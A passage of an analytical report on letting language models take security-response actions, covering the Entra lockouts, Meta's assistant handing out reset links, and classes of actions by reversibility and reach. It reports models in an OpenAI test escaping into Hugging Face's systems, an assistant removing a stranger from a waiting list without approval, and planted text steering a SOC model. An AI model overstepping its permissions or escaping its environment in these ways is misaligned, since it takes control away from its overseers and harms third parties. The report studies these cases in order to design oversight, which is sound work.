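Microsoft gave a different explanation in a statement that its support staff sent to customers. It said that invalidating the tokens had "inadvertently generated alerts" that users' credentials might be compromised. A spokesperson confirmed to TechRadar that the alerts were a mistake. The two explanations are compatible, because the log shows that MACE revoked the tokens and the statement explains why Microsoft wanted them revoked. The administrators were probably right that MACE was involved but wrong to assume that it had misread passwords. Microsoft's statement doesn't mention MACE, so the connection is an inference.

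Microsoft dated the alerts to between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on 20 April, a day after the log entries. Since 05:01 falls inside that window, someone at Microsoft most likely wrote down the wrong date.

The statement gave no total for locked accounts. The administrator at Office 365 for IT Pros had one locked account. *Microsoft Entra Lockouts Spark Concern Over New Security Feature Rollout* (Apostol, 2025) relays much bigger numbers from other administrators, including a service provider that lost access to a third of its managed accounts within an hour and someone who received more than 20,000 alerts overnight. Nobody seems to have verified these individual reports.

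Administrators got little help from Microsoft's channels at first. Office 365 for IT Pros found nothing about the problem on the service health dashboard, where Microsoft announces faults. TechRadar reported that another customer heard that there was an outage in their region, although nobody had logged one. So each organisation had to decide for itself whether its identity provider's warning about stolen passwords was wrong.

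To repair an account, an administrator could mark the user as safe or have the user reset the password. Petri recommended checking when each account's risk rating last changed and marking as safe only the accounts that this incident had affected. Clearing the whole list at once might also have cleared an account that really had been stolen.

No language model is known to have played any part in the lockouts, and the error could happen without one. Microsoft had a good reason to invalidate the tokens, but the procedure produced an alert that gave a false reason. The alert raised the users' risk rating from zero to high, and rules that block high-risk users then locked them out automatically, as intended. If a customer had tested such a rule on the previous year's sign-ins, it would probably have performed well, because the faulty signal had been reliable until then.

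A language model in the same position would have received the same false signal. It might have done better than a fixed rule if it had detected that many accounts changed rating at the same moment, or that some of them had no password to leak. But a model that investigates one alert at a time cannot detect the simultaneous changes. Given a hundred alerts marked "leaked credentials, high risk", it would reach a verdict on each that was reasonable from the alert but wrong because of the same false signal.

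More organisations are now likely to act on that rating. Marcussen (2026) reports in *MC1507808* that Microsoft has created a policy called "Require risk remediation for high-risk users" in its customers' tenants. Microsoft planned to switch it on in the week of 28 October 2026 for every customer who did nothing. Marcussen points out that Microsoft retired its older risk policies on 1 October, so some customers had no such protection in the meantime, perhaps without knowing it. The new policy gives those customers protection, but it also means that a false "high risk" rating could block people at organisations that never wrote a rule about it.

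Microsoft first ran the policy for 30 days in report-only mode, which records what a rule would have done without changing anything. That gives administrators a chance to find the service accounts and exceptions that the policy would catch every month. The trial would have warned them of the April 2025 incident only if the false alerts had fallen within those 30 days.

### Access for the wrong person: Meta's support assistant, April to May 2026

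Locked-out Instagram users could wait weeks for help. In December 2025, Meta announced an AI support assistant, promising to make account recovery "faster and simpler", according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026). The assistant reached users in March. Isaac and Tan (2026) report in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* that Meta credits its automated support agents with a 30% rise last year in the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts.

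The assistant could, among other things, have a password reset link emailed. This action was automatic because no person decided on the individual case, and it gave access to whoever received the link.

The system failed to check whether the email address a person gave was the one on the account. If the addresses didn't match, it should have rejected the request, but it sent the link anyway. Meta explained this in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general. SecurityWeek quotes the same explanation from Meta's notice to Maine.

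The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 17 April as the start of the breach, 31 May as the date Meta discovered it, and 20,225 people as the total affected, 30 of them in Maine. Meta counted users without two-factor authentication whose password was reset through the tool and whose account an outsider had probably entered. In its letter, Meta calls the count an upper bound because some of these users may have reset their own passwords to recover their accounts.

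Internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw give a larger total of roughly 34,000 affected accounts. Attackers breached 20,000 of them, which matches the official count, and took or changed the usernames of more than 3,500. Isaac and Tan don't explain the other 14,000, but two-factor authentication may have protected some of them, since a new password alone would not have let an attacker in.

The attackers said their method failed against accounts with two-factor authentication, according to Krebs on Security (2026), which matches Meta's account. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reports that a well-known researcher lost an account that had it switched on, and that takeovers continued after Meta announced a fix, but nobody has confirmed either claim. Meta and the attackers had opposite reasons to mislead, so their agreement is stronger evidence than scattered reports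 from a chaotic weekend. If they are right, the attack failed where accounts had a check that did not depend on the assistant.

Meta denies that its AI was at fault. It wrote in the letter that the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in a separate piece of code. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, gave a different diagnosis, telling Krebs on Security that chatbots are as open to persuasion as human support staff. If Meta is right, nobody had to persuade the model, because the check was missing no matter how a person asked.

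Meta's defence is plausible, but it reflects poorly on the design. The assistant could trigger a password reset, and nothing between its request and the reset compared two email addresses, a check that ordinary software does without error. A stricter model might have refused some of the requests, but its decisions would still have been guesses about something that the account database recorded. In December Meta had written that its systems recognised people's usual devices and locations "better than ever", but a familiar location only makes it more likely, not certain, that the owner is making the request.

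Meta took 44 days to discover the breach, whereas administrators noticed the Entra lockouts within hours. Krebs on Security reports that on the day of the discovery, instructions for the attack were spreading on Telegram and attackers were defacing famous accounts. Engadget cites a report by 404 Media that Telegram users had discussed the flaw since March. This suggests that Meta found the breach because the attackers stopped being discreet. Its monitoring may have had few signs to detect, because a takeover and a genuine recovery look much alike to the company. In both, someone asks for help, receives a link, sets a new password and signs in. Meta still couldn't fully separate the two when it counted the victims, and a metric based on completed recoveries would have counted both as successes for the assistant.

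On the day it discovered the breach, Meta disabled the assistant's recovery tool, removed the faulty code and cancelled every reset link it had produced. Because cancelling links didn't help people whose accounts attackers had already entered, Meta also required a security check on all potentially affected accounts before anyone could use them, and told the owners to reset their passwords. It promised to fix the email check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. Meta could not say what the intruders had read, but it may have included private messages.

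The internal documents describe a less drastic response. Isaac and Tan report that Meta staff agreed "to leave all products on" and to pause one experiment, a password-recovery chat on Instagram. That fits the letter if the paused experiment was the faulty route, but neither source makes this clear. By September, Meta was preparing to offer account recovery through the assistant in more countries, according to the Swedish report *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton* in Dagens PS. The report also says victims complained that they couldn't reach a person to get their accounts back.

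### A response that stops halfway

Both incidents involved accounts at a single provider. A cross-domain action has a further problem, which is that part of it can fail.

Suppose the thief has stolen the account of a developer at the accountant's company. The security software has to take three steps: disable her account at the identity provider, isolate her laptop from the network, and suspend her cloud access keys, the secret codes her programs use to sign in to AWS. It disables the account at 10:05 and isolates the laptop a minute later. Its command to suspend the keys then fails because it lacks a permission in AWS.

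If the attack is real, the thief can still use the keys, because programs that sign in with them bypass the company's identity provider. The thief has also lost the developer's account and so knows that someone has noticed. The developer, who knows better than anyone which keys exist and what they run, can't sign in or use her laptop. The company may now be worse off than it was at 10:04. If the alarm is false, she loses her working day, and whoever helps her must first find out which steps ran.

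Such failures are easy to build in by accident. Microsoft lists separate requirements for almost every action its attack disruption feature can take. The customer needs one product to contain a device, and another product's sensor to disable an account in an on-premises directory. That sensor must be installed on the server that manages the directory and have the right permissions. Actions in Okta or AWS need a connector for each service. Microsoft warns that leaving some boxes unticked while connecting Microsoft 365 can make critical actions fail. An administrator may have set all this up correctly two years ago and not know that a colleague has since changed a permission in AWS.

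A response with more steps is more likely to be left partly done. If each step works 98% of the time and failures are independent, a three-step response finishes completely in 0.98^3, or 94%, of cases. With five steps the figure is 90%. Almost all the remaining cases are partial failures, since all the steps rarely fail together. A team that runs a five-step response twice a day would have to sort out about six half-finished responses a month.

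The repair is harder than the action because each part has its own owner and its own method.

| Step | Usual owner | How to undo it | What the undo doesn't restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the account | Identity team | Enable it again | Ended sessions, so the user must sign in again everywhere |
| Isolate the laptop | Device or IT support team | Release it from isolation | Transfers and remote work that broke off |
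| Suspend the cloud keys | Cloud team | Reactivate the keys | Jobs that failed in the meantime |

When the developer calls the help desk, the person who answers may be able to enable her account but not release her laptop or do anything about her keys. The help desk may close the ticket once she can sign in, even though a nightly job that relies on one of her keys keeps failing.

The damage also depends on which command the model chose. An administrator can reactivate a suspended key, but after a deletion somebody has to issue a new key and put it into every program that used the old one. Microsoft has recently made some of these actions easier to reverse. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Entra pushes passkeys, tightens identity security* (2026) describes a setting that deactivates an application, so that it can't sign anyone in, but keeps its configuration and permissions. Another feature,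 still in preview, lets administrators restore deleted devices. Neither existed for most of the time when people were writing the response playbooks now in use, so an old playbook may still call for deletion where deactivation is now possible.

A script that simply reverses every step can cause a new error. Suppose the response was meant to disable three accounts, but one was already disabled because its owner had left the company. If the script enables all three, it restores a former employee's access. To avoid this, the software must record each account's state before the action as well as the command it sent. The order of the repairs also matters, because enabling the developer's account while a thief still controls her laptop would give the thief access to the account again.

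### Automations that undo each other

A successful response can later be undone. Many companies run a job that compares the staff list with the account directory and corrects any differences, so that new employees can sign in on their first day. Microsoft warns that a job that keeps active employees' accounts enabled could re-enable one that attack disruption has just disabled.

Suppose the response disables the developer's account at 10:05. At 11:00 the staff job runs, finds an active employee with a disabled account and enables it. The thief, who still has the password, tries again at 11:10 and gets in. Neither program has a bug, and both acted on correct information, since she still works there and someone had stolen her account. The incident record still lists the account as disabled, which was true when the software wrote it.

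If the detection then fires again, the two programs may alternate for hours, and each log will contain only successes. Someone who reads only one log would see nothing wrong.

The same conflict can prolong a false alarm. If an administrator re-enables the accountant's account by hand while the alert is still open or her risk rating is still high, the rule blocks her again. During the Entra lockouts, administrators solved this by marking users as safe, which corrected the rating that had caused the block.

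A language model could make such a conflict worse by misdiagnosing its cause. When an account is re-enabled an hour after the security team disabled it, it looks very much as if an attacker is trying to keep access. Without information about the staff job, a model could reasonably identify the job's service account as compromised and recommend suspending it. New employees would then have no accounts, and people who had left might keep theirs. The information that would prevent this mistake is probably held by a different department. Microsoft advises customers to check for such automations when they set up attack disruption. The same check makes sense for any playbook that a model can start.

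### Lockouts that an attacker provokes

Attackers can lock people out of their accounts without breaking in. To prevent password guessing, most identity providers lock an account after too many failed sign-ins, so anyone who knows a username can trigger the lock by entering wrong passwords. In an early 2026 campaign against Entra ID accounts, failed attempts locked out roughly 28% of the targeted users, according to The Hacker News' *OAuth Client ID Spoofing Lets Attackers Validate Stolen Microsoft Entra Credentials* (2026). The lockouts were a side effect of checking stolen passwords, so the campaign shows that outsiders can lock out many people but not that anyone has yet set out to do so.

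Attackers can deliberately trigger automatic actions, and broader actions let them do more damage. A lock after failed sign-ins affects one account and usually ends by itself after a short time. A playbook for suspected account theft may disable the account until an analyst reviews it, end every session and isolate the user's laptop. The attacker only has to make the account look stolen to trigger these actions, and planted text may be enough if a language model makes the decision.

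For an attacker who stages evidence to trigger lockouts, the most useful targets are accounts that other people depend on, such as those of the administrators who would respond to a real attack, or a service account that runs deliveries. An attacker could also provoke so many false lockouts that the company switches the automation off, and then begin the real attack. Neither tactic requires a flaw in the software, which would be responding to the staged evidence as designed.

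If the playbook waits for stronger evidence before acting, an attacker finds it harder to frame an innocent user, but a real thief also gets more time in the mailbox. It is better to rely on evidence that an outsider can't easily produce. Anyone can generate ten failed sign-ins, but a successful sign-in with the right password, followed by a new rule that forwards all mail to an outside address, requires the attacker to have actually taken over the account, so locking it is the right response.

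## How to classify a decision before automating it

A single security alert could lead a model to read a log, end a session, disable an account or change the sign-in rules for the whole company. Reading the wrong log wastes a few seconds, while a wrong change to the sign-in rules can stop everyone from working. A team therefore has to classify the actions a model can order rather than the alerts it reads. An alert's severity rating describes the harm an attacker could do if the alert is real, so it doesn't help the team estimate the harm of responding to a false alert.

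People need to do this classification before the model runs. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, planted text that persuades a SOC's model to disable an account could also persuade it that this step is too minor to need approval.

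### Five questions to ask of each action

Does the action grant access, deny it or only read? Some actions, such as a password reset, do two of these at once, and both answers count. "Only read" should mean the action changes nothing and sends nothing outside the company. A model that uploads a suspicious attachment to an outside scanning service discloses the attachment, even though the step seems like a lookup.

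The classification should record who can undo the action, how fast, and whether the undo depends on the system that the action changes. It should name a role and give a time that the team has measured, preferably at night or on a weekend. An administrator working from home who mistakenly blocks all sign-ins from outside the office can't sign in to remove the block. Less obviously, the console that releases an isolated laptop may use the company's single sign-on, so a technician whose account the same playbook disabled can't open it. Security Boulevard's *Agentic AI in the SOC*, an article for security leaders, takes the strict view that a team with an unclear or brittle rollback isn't ready for autonomous execution.

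The reach of a wrong action is the number of people and systems it would affect. The team can usually count these from records, such as a group's member list or the applications an account has signed in to. The count depends on how far back the team looks. Thirty days of logs can miss a monthly payroll job, and only logs covering more than a year will reliably include the job that closes the annual accounts.

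Just before an action runs, software has to check the directory and a list that people maintain to see whether the target is a privileged account or a service account. An earlier check may be out of date, because an ordinary employee can become an administrator within a day. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn of a similar error in agents' own permissions, where a system checks them once at start-up and an attacker later exploits the outdated result.

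A team can check in advance whether an attacker could have written the evidence for an action by listing everything that may trigger it. If a help-desk ticket alone is enough, an attacker could have written it. Faking the evidence is much harder for an outsider when the trigger must include an entry in the identity provider's sign-in log.

The six agencies recommend classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The five questions cover only impact and reversibility. They omit the likelihood of an error because a new prompt or model version can change it suddenly, but doesn't change what the payroll account can access. The team considers likelihood later, when it weighs the harm from a wrong action against the harm from waiting.

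### Four decision classes

The answers lead to four classes. They are an original synthesis, not a published standard, and nobody has tested them in a working SOC.

| Class | Actions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading only | The system, unattended |
| 2 | A temporary limit on one ordinary account or device in one system, with a tested undo | The system, if the team has judged the cost of errors acceptable |
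| 3 | Disabling an account, resetting a credential, or any cross-domain action | A person approves each case |
| 4 | Granting access, changing a privileged or service account, changing organisation-wide policy, or anything that nobody can undo | People; the model may only gather evidence |

A combined action takes the highest class among its parts, and at least class 3 if it spans systems. Ending the accountant's sessions and isolating her laptop for a few hours are each class 2, but a response that does both is class 3, because one part can fail while the other succeeds, and two teams would have to repair it. A team should count everything the system does in response to one incident as a single action. Otherwise, the system could send the two commands a minute apart and treat each as a separate class 2 action.

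Ending a session only because of a phishing report from the email system is a cross-domain action too. It belongs in class 3 because it depends on matching an email address to an account ID, and the match can be wrong. But if the sign-in log alone would justify ending the session, a matching report from the email system shouldn't raise the class, because that would penalise a team for gathering more evidence.

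Evidence from a single system can also raise a decision's class. If an attacker could have written all the evidence that triggers a class 2 action, the action should move to class 3 so that a person reviews the evidence first.

Class 2 differs from class 3 mainly in that a wrong lockout ends by itself. A one-hour block on new sign-ins expires, for example, while a disabled account stays disabled until someone notices. A team can therefore move an action from class 3 to class 2 by making it expire. The expiry has to come from a timer that people set in advance. If the model decides to restore the account early, it is granting access, which is a class 4 action.

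These classes are stricter than the rules some current products follow. Microsoft's attack disruption and Blackpoint's agent both suspend accounts without approval. Approval takes time, and a thief can forward a lot of mail in twenty minutes. But while an analyst decides whether to disable the account, the system could take two class 2 actions at the identity provider: end the accountant's sessions and block new sign-ins for an hour. If no analyst is available within the hour, the block expires and the thief can sign in again.

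### Ten actions, classified

The table assumes that the employee is not an administrator and that the team has tested each undo.

| Action | Effect on access | Undo | Reach if wrong | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an employee's sign-in log | None | Not needed | None | 1 |
| End an employee's sessions | Denies | The employee signs in again | One person, for minutes | 2 |
| Block an employee's new sign-ins for one hour | Denies | A timer ends the block | One person, for an hour | 2 |
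| Isolate an employee's laptop for four hours | Denies | A timer or the device team releases it | One person, for half a day | 2 |
| Disable an employee's account | Denies | The identity team enables it | One person and their dependants at work, until someone notices | 3 |
| Disable an account and isolate the laptop | Denies | Two teams, separately | One person, in two systems | 3 |
| Reset an employee's second sign-in factor | Denies, and may grant | The help desk, after an identity check | One person, or a thief gains the account | 3 or 4 |
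| Re-enable a disabled account | Grants | Disabling it again, which can't take back what a thief has read | Everything the account opens | 4 |
| Rotate a service credential | Denies the old secret, grants a new one | Restoring the old secret, if it still exists | Every program that uses it | 4 |
| Change a sign-in policy | Either | An administrator who can still sign in | Everyone under the policy | 4 |

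The risk of a command depends on its target. Ending a person's session is safe mainly because they can sign in again. A nightly job can't answer a prompt on a phone, so ending its session may stop it until an engineer intervenes. Security Boulevard lists revoking one session among the actions that are often safe to automate, but requires approval for revoking tokens across the whole organisation.

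Rotating a credential means replacing a secret, such as a password or key, with a new one. People tend to underestimate its risk because it is routine maintenance. Every program that still uses the old secret stops working, and often nobody has a complete list of those programs. Some services accept both secrets for a while, which makes a mistake much easier to repair. The action still stays in class 4 because the target is a service account.

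A change to a sign-in policy can also effectively grant access. If a model exempts a user from the second sign-in factor because of a ticket about a lost phone, it makes that account easier to steal.

Closing an alert as a false alarm doesn't fit the classes well, because it is more than reading but changes nobody's access. A reasonable compromise is to treat it as class 2 for ordinary accounts, provided that analysts can reopen closed alerts and regularly check a sample of them. People would decide whether to close alerts about privileged and service accounts.

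### Two cases near a boundary

Resetting a second sign-in factor could be class 3 or class 4, depending on who can register the next one. Suppose the model removes the accountant's registered phone in response to signs that a thief has added his own. If she has to visit the help desk with her identity card to register a new phone, the reset only denies access, and it is class 3 like any other credential reset. But some systems let the next person who signs in with the right password register a phone. If the thief, who has the password, signs in before she does, the reset gives him the account and a second factor that she doesn't have. In such a system the reset grants access and belongs in class 4. Pondurance's service, which makes compromised users set up multi-factor authentication again where policy permits, has to deal with this problem.

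In the boundary case in Security Boulevard's article, an agent responds to an alert about suspicious token activity on an "admin" identity by disabling the account, revoking its sessions and isolating two machines. The account is actually a service account for an integration that brings in revenue, so the response causes an outage. In this classification, privileged accounts and service accounts are both in class 4, so a person would have made the decision despite the wrong label.

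The opposite mistake, labelling a service account as an employee's, is worse. Suppose an employee named Keller set up the payroll export five years ago under his own account, "m.keller", and it still runs there. The directory lists an ordinary employee, so a one-hour block looks like class 2, but if the block begins on the evening of the payroll run, nobody gets paid on time. The team can't tell this from the name and job title, but they might from the sign-in log. An account that signs in from a server at 02:00 on the last day of each month, and never from a phone, probably belongs to a program. The team should treat such an account as a service account until someone has checked.

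### Where published schemes draw their lines

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a research system with three permission tiers. A trained decision policy chooses each step of an investigation, and a language model explains the result to the analyst. Tier 1 covers read-only queries, which run freely. Tier 2 covers reversible containment, such as quarantining an inbox, which runs automatically after a second language-model component, the critic, has checked the reasoning. Tier 3 covers irreversible, high-stakes actions, which run only after an analyst clicks to approve them.

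The scheme is simple, but its details conflict. Vallabhaneni and colleagues write that the system can't change any infrastructure without a person's approval, which would rule out the automatic part of Tier 2. They count disconnecting a machine from the network as irreversible, although someone can reconnect it. They name disabling an account as an action that directly affects the business but don't place it in any tier.

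*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy. At L0 a person does the work, and at L1 the machine proposes but the person decides and acts. At L2 the machine acts after a person approves the individual case. At L3 it acts alone within limits a person set in advance, and someone can stop it. At L4 it acts alone, and people learn of it afterwards or not at all. Some decisions always stay with a person, including changing the limits themselves and disabling a security control.

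The levels adapt a model that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. They rated automation separately at four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Ghanem uses only the last two stages. Rating the stages separately suits a SOC, where a model may gather evidence unsupervised while a person still chooses every response.

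Five criteria determine the highest level an action may have:

- consequence, the severity of the harm if the action is wrong;
- reversibility, which Ghanem considers the most important;
- time-criticality, which compares the time available with the time a competent person needs for a review;
- verifiability, meaning whether a check exists that is independent of the acting model;
- adversarial exposure, meaning whether an attacker can influence the inputs.

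L4 requires low consequence, fast automatic undo, a strong independent check and little exposure to attackers. An action qualifies for L3 if it misses only one of those conditions, or if it is too urgent for human review but is reversible or easy to verify. L2 is for actions that are consequential or hard to undo and can wait for review. L1 applies when verification is weak and either consequence or exposure to attackers is high.

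An action can meet the conditions for more than one level. Disabling the accountant's account qualifies for L3 because it is reversible and urgent: the identity team can re-enable the account within minutes, and the thief is already reading her mail. But if no independent check can establish that the account is stolen, and the thief could have forged part of the evidence, the action also meets the conditions for L1. Ghanem doesn't say which level then applies. Since the levels are maximums, the lower one seems the safer reading.

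Roy and Singh (2026), in *AgentSOC*, use a score instead of tiers. For each possible response, they compute

score = 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact

where the weights 0.7 and 0.3 are adjustable. In their example, a thief has phished a finance analyst's credentials and is moving from the analyst's workstation towards a database server. Isolating the workstation has a containment value of 0.92 and an impact of 0.15, which gives 0.599. Disabling the account scores 0.498 and monitoring only 0.105, so the system recommends isolation.

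With these weights, disabling the account would score higher than monitoring it no matter how much the business would be harmed. Suppose the account had belonged to payroll software and its business impact were 1.0, apparently the top of the scale, instead of 0.30. Disabling it would still score 0.7 × 0.84 − 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.288, well above monitoring. Roy and Singh add a separate check that sends high-impact plans to an analyst, but they don't give its threshold, which would determine whether a case like this gets reviewed. The formula also has no term for reversibility. The high containment value for isolating the workstation is doubtful too, because a thief with the analyst's password may be able to sign in from another machine.

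| Action | Vallabhaneni and colleagues | Ghanem | Security Boulevard | The four classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence | Unattended | Unattended | Unattended | Unattended |
| End or limit one session | Unattended after the critic's check | Unattended within preset limits | Unattended within tight limits | Unattended if the cost of errors is acceptable |
| Isolate one machine | Person approves | Unattended if the team has tested restoration | Unattended with automatic expiry | Unattended if ordinary, temporary and in one system |
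| Disable an ordinary employee's account | Not placed | Not placed | Not placed | Person approves |
| Change an organisation-wide policy | Person approves | Only people, if it disables a control | Person approves | Only people |

The three schemes classify reading the same way and are broadly consistent on actions that affect everyone, but they differ on isolating a machine. None of them gives guidance on disabling an ordinary employee's account, which several products already do without human involvement.

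None of these classifications has been properly tested. Vallabhaneni and colleagues ran SENTINEL-RL on eight days of sign-in data from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where 91% of its detections were right and it found 87% of the labelled attack events. But the policy could choose only four kinds of lookup and a final verdict, so the test included no containment actions to assign to a tier. Roy and Singh demonstrated AgentSOC on an alert derived from the same laboratory's data. They used an invented network of 50 nodes and simplified impact scores, and every response was a dry run. Ghanem reports no new experiment and sets out hypotheses for others to test.

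### Whether a second model can stand in for a person

SENTINEL-RL's Tier 2 relies on the critic instead of an analyst. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend requiring approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and from a human as well when the stakes are high. A second model may not be enough, however. Ghanem points out that models that share training data or a common ancestor tend to make the same mistakes, so the second model often approves the errors it should catch.

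Let *b* be the probability that the first model orders a wrong action on a given alert, and *t* the probability that the second model fails to stop it. Averaged over all alerts, the rate at which wrong actions get through is

P(wrong action) = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

where E is the average and Cov, the covariance, is positive when the same alerts are hard for both models. People who multiply the two error rates leave out the covariance.

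Missing facts can cause most of the wrong lockouts that a second model fails to catch. Suppose 900 of 1,000 alerts contain all the facts the models need. For these alerts, the first model orders a wrong lockout 2% of the time, and the second misses 5% of those errors. The other 100 alerts lack a fact that both models need, such as the backup schedule. For these, the first model is wrong 80% of the time, and the second misses 90% of the errors. The average rates across all alerts are 9.8% and 13.5%, and multiplying them predicts about 13 uncaught wrong lockouts. The actual number is 73, of which 72 come from the alerts with the missing fact. Ghanem calls the ratio of the actual to the predicted rate the coincident-failure ratio, which is 5.5 here. A ratio of 1 would mean that the models fail independently.

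Second opinions from other models still help. Ghanem cites an experiment with programs written by AI agents, in which a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining five versions gave less than half the improvement that would have been possible if they had failed independently. Both experiments concerned code, so the figures for security alerts may differ. A team could use past alerts with known outcomes to measure how much of the possible improvement its own models achieve. Until it has, a second model's approval is a poor reason to move an action into a lower class.

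### What official guidance asks for

The joint guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced on 1 May is the closest thing to an official classification. The agencies want a human to approve in advance any action where an error would have serious consequences. Their examples are system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. They also want a person to review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. They set no numerical thresholds and leave the detailed classification to each organisation.

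The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that organisations should use agentic AI only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which is much stricter than the rest of their guidance. Read literally, this would stop agents from disabling accounts even with approval. But the agencies also explain how to approve high-stakes actions, which would be pointless if nobody were supposed to automate them.

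A July statement by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggests a milder reading. The directorate issued it after models in an OpenAI test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It still expects agents to become a powerful aid to cyber defenders. It advises organisations to start with lower-risk uses and expand gradually, to require approval for riskier activities, and to have a way to reverse actions where necessary.

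NIST, the US standards agency, is developing overlays, which are selections of security controls from its SP 800-53 catalogue for particular uses. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, which NIST updated and renamed in October 2026, lists single agents and groups of agents as proposed use cases. The only annotated outline on the page covers predictive AI, so the page doesn't yet give a SOC a way to classify agent actions.

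OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, classifies risks rather than actions. The top ten risks for AI agents that OWASP (2025) published in December include tool misuse and the abuse of identities and privileges. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the identity risk as agents reusing, escalating or leaking inherited access. OWASP's list helps a team anticipate how an action could go wrong, but it doesn't help them decide whether disabling an account needs approval.

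Requiring approval for every action can weaken oversight. In its design guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, AWS warns that reviewers who see every action start to approve without thinking. It recommends pausing an agent only where human judgment changes the outcome. This is a good reason to keep classes 1 and 2 as large as safety allows, so that reviewers have time for class 3 cases, where they need to see the evidence before they decide.

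### How a "low risk" label hides reach

In August 2026 an AI assistant tried to book gym classes for its user. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), it reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't approved this, and the assistant couldn't reverse it.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded by advising people to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Almost anyone would have called booking a gym class low risk, but the harm came from one command that the assistant used to do it. Asking the five questions about that command, rather than about the whole task, would have exposed the problem. Removing someone from a waiting list denies them a place and affects a person other than the user, and the assistant had no way to undo it.

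Security tasks can hide the same problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that installs software updates and has broad permission to change files. Someone outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying evidence that may be impossible to recover, even though its job of installing updates sounds harmless.

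A label such as "block one IP address" can mislead because many people may share that address. Colleagues may share the São Paulo address, and an office with 300 employees may reach the internet through a single one. Security Boulevard lists blocking one IP address for a short time among the actions that are often safe to automate, but blocking a shared address affects more than one account or device, so it doesn't qualify for class 2. If the block applies to every sign-in, it is an organisation-wide policy change. Before blocking the address, software can count how many employees signed in from it in the past month.

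## When an action may run without approval

Security staff disagree about how much harm a wrongly locked account does. Thurner and colleagues interviewed one analyst who considered a slow response riskier than a language model's mistakes. If the model locks the wrong account, the analyst said, "it's not a big deal, the admin can unlock it the next day". Another analyst called automatic responses too risky and doubted that they were feasible. A SOC manager worried that a model might isolate a critical server or block a business partner's domain.

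Each analyst can be right about different accounts. If software wrongly locks the Frankfurt accountant out at 6 p.m., she loses an evening of email. If it wrongly locks the account that sends the company's payments, and an administrator doesn't unlock it until the next day, that night's payments are late. The analysts' jobs may also explain part of the disagreement. The first works in a company's own SOC, while the second works for a managed service, where a mistake locks out a customer.

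The security chiefs in the study said automation is essential because there are billions of alerts a day. That volume is a good reason to let software sort alerts, but only a small fraction of alerts call for a lockout, so it doesn't show that lockouts should run without approval.

### Weighing a wrong lockout against a delay

Suppose a model flags an account as stolen, and the system can either lock it at once or wait for a person to approve. Three quantities determine which is cheaper:

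- *p* is the probability that someone really has stolen the account.
- *D* is the expected loss from waiting for approval if the account is stolen.
- *E* is the cost of locking the account if it isn't.

Acting at once does harm only if the account isn't stolen, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *E*. Waiting does harm only if it is, so its expected cost is *p* × *D*. Acting is cheaper when *pD* > (1 − *p*)*E*, which rearranges to

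*p* > *E* / (*D* + *E*)

*D* includes only the damage the thief does between the alert and the person's decision. The formula leaves out the harm a correct lockout causes, because a person would have approved the same lockout a little later.

The decision classes allow a lock on an ordinary employee's account to run unattended if a timer ends it the next morning. If a wrong lock costs $200 and waiting costs $2,000, the threshold is 200/2,200, or 9.1%. For a payment service account, a wrong lock might cost $50,000 and waiting $5,000, so the threshold is 90.9%. These figures are illustrative, but they show that the same evidence can justify locking one account and not the other.

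### How likely a flagged account is to be stolen

As with Amazon's agent in SIR-Bench, *p* falls when few of the alerts are real. Suppose the SOC receives 5,000 alerts, of which 2% are real, and the model flags 95% of the real ones and 3% of the harmless ones. It then flags 95 of the 100 real attacks and 147 of the 4,900 harmless alerts, so *p* is 95/242, or 39%.

| | Employee's account | Payment service account |
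|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong lock (*E*) | $200 | $50,000 |
| Loss from waiting (*D*) | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Threshold for acting at once | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| Expected cost of acting at *p* = 39% | $121 | $30,400 |
| Expected cost of waiting at *p* = 39% | $785 | $1,960 |
| Cheaper choice | Lock at once | Wait for approval |

The decision classes already leave changes to service accounts to people, and at this accuracy the sum supports that rule.

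A team will have to guess *D* and *E*, but the guesses can be far off without changing the decision. With 95 true flags for every 147 false ones, acting is cheaper as long as *E* is less than about 0.65 times *D*. The cost of wrongly locking out the employee could rise from $200 to nearly $1,300 before waiting became cheaper. For the payment account, the cost of a wrong action would have to fall from $50,000 to about $3,200 before acting became cheaper.

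A much better model could also change the answer for the payment account. To reach 90.9% while still catching 95 attacks, it could wrongly flag at most 9 of the 4,900 harmless alerts, or less than 0.2% of them, compared with 3% in the example.

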